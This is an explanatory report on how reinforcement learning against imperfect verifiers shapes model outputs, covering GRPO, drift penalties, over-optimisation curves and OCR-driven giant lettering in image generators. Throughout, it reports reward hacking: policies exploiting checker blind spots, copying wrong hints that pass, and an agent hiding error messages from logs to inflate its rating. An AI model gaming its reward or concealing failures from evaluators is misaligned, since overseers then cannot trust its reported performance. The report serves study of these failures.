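# How training against a weak verifier reshapes what AI models produce

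## How a verifier's score becomes a training target

Developers first pre-train a large AI model on an enormous body of text or images. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The verifier is usually software, and it often misses things that a person would notice. Training then favours forms the software can recognise, such as oversized lettering in pictures, padded explanations and very long proofs, whether or not those forms suit people.

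The model being trained is called the policy, the number it receives for an output is the reward, and whatever supplies that number is the verifier. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a reward. It also describes a hypothetical verifier that is always right. Such a verifier is often too expensive to run or technically infeasible, so training uses a cheaper, imperfect one. A verifier is weak if it perceives or understands less of an output than the people the output is for.

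### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers are exact-match programs. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program extracts the final answer from the output and compares it with an answer key. For code, the verifier runs the output against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both methods. It also describes an equally weighted reward for layout, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. The model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that the program could reliably find it.

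When an image generator must render words, a text-reading program (optical character recognition, or OCR) reads the lettering in the picture, and a formula turns the reading into a score. *TextPecker* (2026), a paper on lettering in generated images, gives the usual formula, which divides the number of character edits between the reading and the requested text by the length of the requested text, then subtracts the result from 1. If the prompt asks for a sign with the word BAKERY and the program reads BAKFRY, that is one edit in six letters and a reward of 0.83. OCR programs also tend to read malformed letters as correct ones without flagging them, so a sign with a broken E can still get a full score.

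Where no answer key exists, developers can train a second model, a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard recipe. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training fits the reward model R so that the probability of preferring response a to response b equals σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a scores one point higher than b, the predicted probability of preferring a is about 73%. A language model can also make the comparisons, as one did for the 66,000 pairs used to train DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness.

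A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade an output, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with exact checks. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts the value and a program checks it. Criteria that need interpretation go to a judge, which awards 0, 0.5 or 1. An output that fails an essential criterion scores zero, however well it does on the rest. The tasks involve pictures, but the researchers hide them from the judge because a judge that could see them might work out the answer and credit a response that never stated it.

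### From score to update

A common way to turn scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, which differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores every output in the group. The algorithm then computes each output's group-relative advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

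The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability very far in one update.

Take the prompt "What is 16 divided by 64?", an answer key of 1/4, and a crude checker that compares characters. Suppose the policy produces four outputs:

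| Output | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: divides both numbers by 16, writes 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| B: works out the decimal, writes 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| C: divides 64 by 16, writes 4 | 0 | −1 |
| D: strikes out the 6 in both numbers, writes 1/4 | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing output gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failing one gets −1. The algorithm applies that number to every token (word or word fragment) in the output, so opening phrases, layout and digressions become more or less likely along with the step that determined the score.

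An output's advantage also depends on the scores of the other outputs in its group. If all four outputs pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, filters out such groups. If only one of the four passes, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If only one of sixteen passes, it gets +3.87. Rare passes are therefore reinforced most strongly, even when the verifier passed them by mistake.

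The same procedure works for pictures once the generator has some randomness. Many current image generators turn a given starting noise into a picture deterministically. *TextPecker* describes a variant of the procedure, called Flow-GRPO, that adds randomness during generation to produce a varied group of pictures to compare.

Weak verifiers are appealing largely because training requires so many scores. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement alone, for 10,400 steps, with 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million scored outputs in roughly 198 hours. A person scoring one output per minute would need about 44 years of full-time work. Egashira and colleagues note that a state-of-the-art language model may also be too expensive to run as the verifier, which makes smaller models and simple code analysers attractive. For many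 tasks, no exact check exists. A program can compare the final answer to a question about a photograph with an answer key, but it has no key for judging whether the response described the scene well.

### Limits on drift, and selection without training

Training a policy to maximize reward can move it far from the model it started as. The original version of GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty from the training objective, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a fixed reference copy of the starting model. KL divergence is the average, over text the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that text to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy produces text the reference model would rarely have written. The penalty is meant to limit the damage from an imperfect reward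 by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which wrote more or less normally.

The strength of the penalty varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient, β, to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model drift further from its starting point. *ReMaRL* (2026), which applies the method to a different class of language model, keeps the penalty as an option. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration, and Yu and colleagues also train without it. Without the penalty, keeping outputs sensible depends more on the verifier.

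A developer can also use a verifier without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use KL divergence to measure how far selection moves outputs from the starting model, and calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000. Selection therefore takes a very large number of outputs to move far from the starting model, but it favours the same features of an output that training would.

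### Why an error becomes an incentive

Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false rejection marks down a good output, as the crude checker did with 0.25 in the table. A false acceptance rewards a bad one. Rewarding output D, which struck out the sixes, is a false acceptance if the developer wants sound reasoning, but not if only the final answer counts.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compiles measured error rates for verifiers. On one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers and language-model judges mostly by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions both ways, and what a verifier tests matters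 more than its type.

In a one-off evaluation, such errors make the measurement less accurate. In training, as Yu and colleagues point out, any systematic scoring mistake becomes an incentive for the policy. Suppose a model gives a tenth of its correct answers as decimals. On a benchmark, the crude checker rejects them and the model loses a tenth of its marks, but its answers don't change, and anyone who notices the error can regrade them. In training, a decimal answer gets a negative advantage whenever a fraction in the same group passes. After enough updates, the policy stops writing decimals and its score rises, though its arithmetic may not have improved.

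A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors only if they depend on some feature of the output. Suppose instead that the errors are random, and the verifier wrongly accepts a share a of bad outputs and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones. The average gap in reward between good and bad outputs then shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. If a is 10% and b is 20%, the gap is 0.7. The signal is weaker, but good outputs still earn more reward on average, and the policy can do nothing to attract or avoid the errors. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a drift penalty applies.

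Egashira and colleagues compared two kinds of verifier error on sums with decimal numbers, where they had a perfect checker and could plant faults in it. When the faulty checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation, the policy first abandoned the notation and then learned the task, ending close to the level it reached with the perfect checker. When the checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and progress stalled because nearly every answer passed. The checker's error rate before training did little to predict this. A policy can thus reshape sound work until the verifier accepts it (accommodation) or produce unsound work that passes (exploitation). Meanwhile, qualities the score doesn't measure can decay (neglect).

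Further training can undo the effect of some false acceptances. Striking out the matching digits in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method fails on nearly every other fraction, so training on other prompts would soon penalise it. Training doesn't correct a trick in this way if the verifier accepts it on prompt after prompt.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Gao and colleagues made the early measurements of how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

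Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n selection follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting harder beyond that point makes outputs worse. For reinforcement learning the curve is d(α − β log d), which bends downward more gradually. More comparison data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. A drift penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. It acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The larger reservation is that the gold score itself came from a model, so the curves describe a proxy trained to imitate another model rather than human judgment.

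Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since accounted for the amount of data as well. The attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 12%.

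Reward hacking is the broader name for cases where the trained reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward model, when the reward kept climbing while performance on competitive programming problems declined. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, and it did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks at all.

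Correct outputs can become less common even as the reward rises. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) splits accepted outputs into correct ones and "hacks", meaning incorrect outputs that pass. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the share of hacks among accepted outputs grows from 10% to 50%, correct outputs fall from 45% to 40% of the total, but the reward curve shows only the rise in acceptance. Moya and colleagues also prove that, for a given verifier, a run in which every accepted output is correct and a run in which some are hacks can leave identical training records, with the same prompts, outputs, scores and updates. To tell them apart, someone has to check accepted outputs by a means other than the verifier.

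## The gap between what the verifier sees and what a person sees

A separate check is necessary because a verifier's score depends on only part of an output. An answer-matching program uses the final answer and ignores the working. A text-reading program turns a picture into a string of characters and drops everything else. What remains is the reduced view of the output. If φ(y) stands for the reduced view of an output y, the reward for answering prompt x with y is

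reward(x, y) = v(x, φ(y))

where v is the rule that scores the view. Two outputs with the same reduced view earn the same reward, however much they differ to a person. (If a judge's grades vary at random, they earn the same reward on average.)

Errors can enter at either step. φ can discard something that matters, such as the scenery behind a sign, or v can incorrectly score what φ keeps. The crude checker that rejected 0.25 had all the characters it needed, but its rule did not treat 0.25 as equal to 1/4. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, likewise separates requirements an evaluator omits from those it assesses wrongly. The policy learns only from the score, so with either kind of error, training may not favor the better of two outputs.

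Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call these groups of equally scored outputs equivalence classes. A valid proof and a fabricated argument, for example, can fall into the same class. They also claim that compressing a goal into a score and optimising for it inevitably leads to reward hacking. That claim is too strong because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, the compression does not prove that hacking must occur. If a user wants only the final number from a calculation, a checker that looks only at that number covers everything the user cares about.

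### Accommodation, exploitation and neglect

Training makes an output more likely when its view, meaning what the verifier sees of it, scores well, and less likely when its view scores badly. If the outputs that become more likely are sound, the policy has learned to put good work into a form the verifier recognises, which is accommodation. If they fail at the task despite scoring well, it is exploitation. Neglect is the decay of qualities that the reward does not protect because they don't affect the view. These three names are this report's own, and researchers often discuss all three effects as reward hacking.

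A single training run can produce accommodation, exploitation and neglect. Suppose the prompt asks for a street scene with a bakery sign. Accommodation would be larger lettering that the program reads more easily. Exploitation would be a broken E that the program reads as a normal E. Neglect would be the loss of shop windows and passers-by from the street behind the sign.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a similar problem with human evaluators who see only part of what an AI agent does. In one example, an agent installing software can improve its rating by hiding error messages from the log, which is all the evaluator sees. In another, the agent clutters the log with needless detail. Assuming that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, the paper proves that a policy optimal for the evaluator's impression but not for the true goal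 must appear to achieve more than it does, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. It calls the first deceptive inflation, which is close to exploitation, and the second overjustification, which is close to accommodation that sacrifices performance.

### How far training shifts the outputs

With a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy that training could reach has a simple form:

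new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. For a given prompt, it differentiates the average reward minus the penalty with respect to each output's probability and sets the result to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. The logarithm of each new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus reward/β, plus a constant. Physicists call the resulting distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

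In an invented example, an image generator has two styles, both with correct text. Small text in a detailed scene has a starting share of 0.8, and giant text has 0.2. The verifier scores small text 0.5 and giant text 1.0, while their values to people are 0.9 and 0.5. Each style's weight is its starting share times e^(score/β). At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 for small text and 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for giant text, so giant text takes 1.48/3.65, or about 40%. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × e⁵ = 119 and 0.2 × e¹⁰ = 4,405, so giant text takes about 97%.

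| | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of giant text | 20% | 40% | 97% |
| Mean verifier score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Mean human value | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

By the end, the verifier score is almost perfect and every image still has the right words, but the images' value to people has fallen by more than a third. These numbers are invented, but in *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a real case of giant text.

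As the penalty weakens (as 1/β increases), mean human value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the verifier's score and human value across the policy's current outputs. The sign of that covariance therefore determines whether a weaker penalty helps or hurts people. In the example, the covariance is negative from the start (−0.032) because people like the higher-scoring style less. Gao and colleagues measured gold scores that rose and later fell, which would fit a covariance that began positive and turned negative as the policy moved toward less familiar outputs.

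When two outputs have the same score, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the generator drew a full background three times as often as a blank one in its giant-text images before training, it would still do so at the optimum. Hiding a quality from the verifier therefore isn't enough to erase it. Hidden qualities decay because they compete with something that raises the score, as scenery competes with lettering for space, or because real training departs from the formula.

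*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO without a drift penalty as a competition between recurring ways of answering a prompt. In this model, the equally correct way that was most common at the start eventually takes over, unless there was an exact tie. The verifier scores all the correct ways the same, but any quality found only in the less common answers disappears with them.

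### When accommodation is harmless

Suppose a pupil starts writing in block capitals because the examiner is short-sighted. The examiner is the verifier, and the blurred page is the reduced view. If the answers are as good as before, this is accommodation. The definition concerns outputs, so it applies whether the pupil planned the change or drifted into it after a few poor marks, and it applies equally to a policy that doesn't represent why capitals score better. If the pupil also stops drawing diagrams too fine for the examiner to see, that is neglect. If the pupil is unsure how to spell a word and scrawls it, hoping the examiner will assume it is right, that is exploitation.

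A form filled in for a scanner is harder to classify, because what counts as a false rejection, and therefore as accommodation, depends on what the task asked for. The applicant prints one letter per box because the scanner can't read joined handwriting. But the form asks for this, and the clerks who use the data never look at the handwriting. Using the boxes is therefore part of the task, and rejecting a form that ignores them is not a false rejection. But if a surname is too long for the boxes, the scanner rejects the correct name and accepts a shortened one that is less useful to the clerks.

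Accommodation is harmless if people value the new form at least as much as the old one and lose nothing else they need. The pupil's capitals are harmless if other readers find them just as easy to read and the pupil still has time to finish. Some accommodation even helps people by improving legibility, or how easily they can tell whether an output is correct.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case with a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. A model from the Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese. A model from the OLMo family instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. After a delay, both models improved at the arithmetic. An English-speaking reader would still be worse off, because the explanations were either in Chinese or full of clutter, and arithmetic accuracy does not measure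 either problem.

### How the effect differs from related problems

When a verifier sees less of an output than a person does, its errors depend on the output itself and can reward particular forms. Random verifier noise is different because a policy can't learn to attract or avoid it.

A developer can also specify the wrong goal. If a rubric for medical advice never mentions clarity, even a verifier that understands every word will give unclear advice full marks. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as any failure of the reward to rank outputs as the developer would. This covers both weak verifiers and bad rubrics, but the two problems need different fixes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training on medical rubrics in which the share of a weak judge's newly credited criteria that the outputs had not met rose from 39% to 65%. A strong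 judge removed that trend. Even so, on 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared responses without the rubric preferred the model as it was before this training.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. It can result from a weak verifier, for example when raters can't check a claim and reward the answer that matches their own opinion. But raters who fully understand an answer may also reward it because they enjoy being agreed with, and in that case the sycophancy isn't caused by gaps in what they can see.

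Adversarial examples are inputs someone has searched for because they make a model fail. Training can find a verifier's flaws without anyone looking for them, and the results, such as giant lettering, are often obvious to people. A verifier that withstands deliberate attacks may also still be exploited during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a model for scoring reasoning steps that resisted one standard type of attack, but a policy trained against the model learned to exploit it.

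### A theory of accepted errors

Moya and colleagues have worked out when exploitation grows, under simplifying assumptions. They assume that the verifier gives a score of 0 or 1 and never changes, though in practice developers may repair it during training, and the policy then adapts to the repair. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in infinitely small steps, and that the verifier accepts every correct output. Correct outputs therefore never need reshaping to pass, so the theory covers exploitation but not accommodation.

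Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks (incorrect outputs that pass). Correct outputs then make up p(1 − q) of the total. At some point in a run, reward rises while correctness falls if and only if there is a moment when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the rate at which hacks displace correct outputs. The right side is the rate at which correct outputs increase because the verifier accepts more outputs overall.

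Moya and colleagues also derive the condition under which the hacked share grows. For each group of outputs, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises that logarithm fastest. With subscripts C for correct outputs, H for hacks and R for rejected outputs, the hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

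The first term is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. It can also be negative and work against hacks. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because each update reinforces hacks that already earn rewards, so hacking can lead to more hacking. In simulations where the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of outputs, correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted outputs were hacks at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

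Another experiment used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, along with six digits to convert, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one wrong digit before it, so the verifier accepted copied hints even though they were wrong. The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 outputs per round and no drift penalty, using five random seeds. On test prompts, average acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

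Correct answers and hacks earned the same reward in this experiment. With a drift penalty, the optimal policy would have kept the ratio between them unchanged on each prompt. If that ratio was similar across prompts, correct answers would have risen from 30.5% of outputs to about 44% as rejected answers disappeared. Instead, correct answers almost vanished. One plausible reason is that hacks were more common at the start, at 39.1% of outputs, and training without a drift penalty widened that lead, much as in the contest that Rad and colleagues describe.

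The experiment made hacking easy, because every prompt contained the hint and the model had already learned to copy it. It therefore shows how training reinforces one known behaviour over another, but provides little evidence of how readily a model would discover a flaw unaided.

The result changed when the researchers added outside checks, giving each accepted output a one-in-four chance of being audited and using the findings to steer training away from hacks. With about 72 audits per run, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct outputs. A drift penalty therefore can't provide that guarantee, although it may still help in a particular case.

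### How much verifier error is tolerable?

Other researchers have found that training still works well with imperfect verifiers. Rad and colleagues analyse the average reward for good outputs minus the average for bad ones, a gap that verifier errors shrink. In their model, if the gap is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and verifier errors affect only how long this takes. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Their experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same change of direction at zero.

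In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems and corrupted its rewards by reversing, with a set probability, every test result for a whole group of outputs. Late in training, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the uncorrupted run at error rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences at the lower error rates. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

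Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so it keeps its sign as long as p is below one half. At a 20% error rate, 60% of the average advantage remains. Corrupting outputs individually did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best average score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the errors affected whole groups and 0.900 with no errors.

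These results concern random errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they state that this does not model persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the verifiers differed in both the number and kinds of errors they made, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference in scores.

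A reduced view can also change the gap that Rad and colleagues treat as decisive. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100%. This cut the gap to about zero, where Rad and colleagues predict that learning stops, and progress did stall. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted strictly fewer kinds of wrong answer, but training ended with worse results, probably because the reward now pushed the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

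Persistent blind spots don't always do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. These programs inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. It is uncertain how often blind spots in real verifiers are this harmless, partly because the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

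## Images made readable to machines: giant text and lost detail

Verifiers have blind spots in image generation, as they do in mathematics and programming. In *GDRO*, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, to write requested words in its pictures, using an OCR program as the verifier. As the OCR score rose, the lettering grew until it crowded out the scene, and people rated the trained model's pictures well below the original model's.

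### How the lettering grew

The training set had 19,653 prompts, each describing a scene that contains text. Typical prompts described a highway billboard about the next petrol station or a jewellery shop window advertising a diamond sale. The researchers used Flow-GRPO, the version of GRPO for image generators (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The generator made 24 pictures for each prompt. Each picture's reward came from the usual formula based on character edits, with a minimum of zero.

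This formula scores lettering that the program can't read as if it were misspelt. In one example, a picture had the right words at a steep slant. People could read them, but the picture scored only 0.50, the same as an eight-letter word when the program recovers four of its letters. Flow-GRPO's picture for the same prompt had larger, upright lettering. It scored 1.0, though the text dominated the picture and details of the scene were missing. If a group contained only these two pictures, the upright one would get an advantage of +1 and the slanted one −1.

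Straightening and enlarging correct words is accommodation, and losing the scene is neglect. In one picture, the neglect went so far that a map became a giant banner with none of the map's features left.

Wang and colleagues then showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures. Each set had one picture from the untrained model, two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training, and one from GDRO, the researchers' own training method. For each set, people picked a winner for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie among the three trained models, giving 420 votes on each criterion.

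| Model | OCR score | Corrected score | Text accuracy votes | Prompt match votes | Quality votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Tie among trained models | | | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

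On text accuracy, 82.62% of the votes were ties, so people saw little difference in spelling between the models with an OCR score of 0.87 and the one with 0.95. Much of the extra score probably came from lettering that was easier for the OCR program to read. People did see a difference in image quality, where the untrained model won 33.10% of the votes and the most optimised one won 8.09%. GDRO's pictures won almost twice as many quality votes as Flow-GRPO's, even though both models scored 0.87.

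The study is small, and a vote for the best of four pictures doesn't measure how much worse the others were. Training also had a real benefit, because the untrained model made attractive pictures but often got the words wrong, which would be a problem on a sign.

### The corrected score

The table's corrected score is an attempt to track this damage automatically. It relies on UnifiedReward, a model that rates pictures from 1 to 5 for prompt match, coherence and style. Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a single number, û, and computed

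corrected score = OCR score × (û − 3) + 0.2

The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw. For the untrained model, û was 3.43, which gives a corrected score of 0.58 × 0.43 + 0.2 = 0.45. At an OCR score of 0.87, û had fallen to 3.40, but the better text raised the corrected score to 0.55. At 0.95, û had fallen to 3.29 and the corrected score dropped to 0.48.

The fall in Flow-GRPO's corrected score depends heavily on the 3 that the formula subtracts from the average rating. Over the whole of training, the average rating dropped by only 4%, but the part above 3 dropped by 31%. If the researchers had subtracted 2 instead, Flow-GRPO's corrected score would have been higher at step 400 than at step 160, and almost level with GDRO's. They chose 3 because the average rating mostly lies between 3 and 4. That is a reasonable way to spread out the numbers, but it doesn't measure how much picture quality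 people would give up for better spelling.

The corrected score also ranks the most optimised model slightly above the untrained one, although the untrained one won four times as many quality votes. The ranking partly reflects the optimised model's improved text, which the score rewards. But UnifiedReward is itself a learned verifier, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure the degree of hacking precisely, so the user study is better evidence.

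Other automatic metrics can miss the damage almost entirely. In *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), a paper on image generators that need only a few steps per picture, the OCR score of a model trained only on an OCR reward rose from 0.49 to 0.89. On a general set of prompts, one quality metric fell from 0.58 to 0.35, while four others changed by less than 2%.

### Holding the generator back

A drift penalty can prevent much of the loss. Liu and colleagues trained another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on an OCR reward with and without one:

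| | Untrained | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR score | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

The penalty barely reduced text accuracy, though training took longer. Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty was not equivalent to stopping training early, unlike the one Gao and colleagues tested on text. But the two quality metrics were measured on a general set of prompts, so they may not detect giant lettering in images meant to contain words. Liu and colleagues report that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

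The penalty is also hard to set. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a related generator that scored 0.80 on OCR with a drift penalty and 0.91 without it. They found that a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one failed to prevent hacking.

GDRO limits the generator in another way, by training it only on pictures made before training begins. The starting model makes 16 pictures for each prompt, the OCR program scores them once, and training uses them in groups of six. Each picture in a group gets a target share proportional to e^(score/0.05), so a picture that scores 1.0 gets about 7.4 times the share of one that scores 0.9. GDRO then adjusts the model so that the pictures' likelihoods, relative to the starting model, follow those shares. To estimate a relative likelihood, it adds noise to a picture and compares how well the current model and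 the starting model remove it. It repeats the calculation without the top picture, and so on down the ranking. An extra term protects the top picture's likelihood, because without that term training lowered it too, though more slowly than the others'.

GDRO reached 0.87 in about half Flow-GRPO's computing time, and its pictures kept most of their detail. One likely reason is that the untrained model rarely drew giant lettering, so the method had few such pictures to learn from. GDRO's corrected score of 0.570 was the highest of any method (0.565 using the ratings in the paper's table, which is still the highest).

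The OCR program stayed the same, so slanted text still lost points. When the researchers loosened GDRO's version of the drift penalty, the OCR score climbed quickly and the corrected score dropped. Their user study included no GDRO model trained to 0.95, the level at which Flow-GRPO's pictures were worst. Because GDRO never learns from new pictures, it may do poorly on tasks that require something the starting model seldom produces.

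### Different rewards, different quirks

An OCR reward can also lead a generator to repeat text rather than enlarge it. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to draw single characters in the style of a film poster's title. The reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to the intended character. The generator learned to exploit this reward by filling the picture with many small copies of the character, although the task called for only one.

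Choi and colleagues fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by e^−(n−1), where n is the number of characters the OCR model detects. An image with two detected characters then keeps 37% of the reward, and one with three keeps 14%. But the count comes from the same OCR model, so any copies it misses carry no penalty.

Some newer rewards discourage repetition from the start. The reward in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), a report on a model that interprets and generates images, divides the text shared by the request and the OCR reading by all the text found in either, so writing a one-word sign twice halves the score. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) rewards complete and accurate text, subtracts a penalty, and factors in the OCR program's confidence in each word. Using confidence may push models further toward large, plain lettering, which is generally easier to recognise.

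None of this helps when the program reads a malformed letter as a normal one. *TextPecker* tested three specialist OCR programs on malformed English lettering, and all three scored zero at detecting it. The researchers then trained a recogniser on malformed characters. It scored 0.86 out of 1, and they used it to build a new reward. Half of that reward depends on whether the words match the request. The other half starts at 1 and drops by five times the share of malformed characters, so one malformed character in ten cuts it to 0.5.

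On FLUX.1-dev, the measured match between the lettering and the requested text rose from 0.34 before training to 0.60 with an ordinary OCR reward and 0.72 with the new one. The comparison is biased toward the new reward, because the same recogniser supplied both that reward and the measurements. The new reward also has no term for the scene around the text.

#### Posters

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosterReward* that reward models that predict what people like score a picture's overall look and neglect typography and layout. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards, including two general preference models. Headlines became more readable, but the posters also filled with illegible small print, like the credits at the bottom of a film poster. One plausible explanation is that small print makes a picture look like a real poster even when no one can read it.

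One of those two models was UnifiedReward, which Wang and colleagues used as the basis of their corrected score. Training against it also made the posters less realistic, which is another reason to treat that score with caution.

Training with an OCR reward made characters more accurate, but the fonts were less attractive and the text blended poorly with the design. The generator also had more trouble with posters that needed several pieces of text. Combining the OCR reward with UnifiedReward made text more accurate but slightly reduced visual quality.

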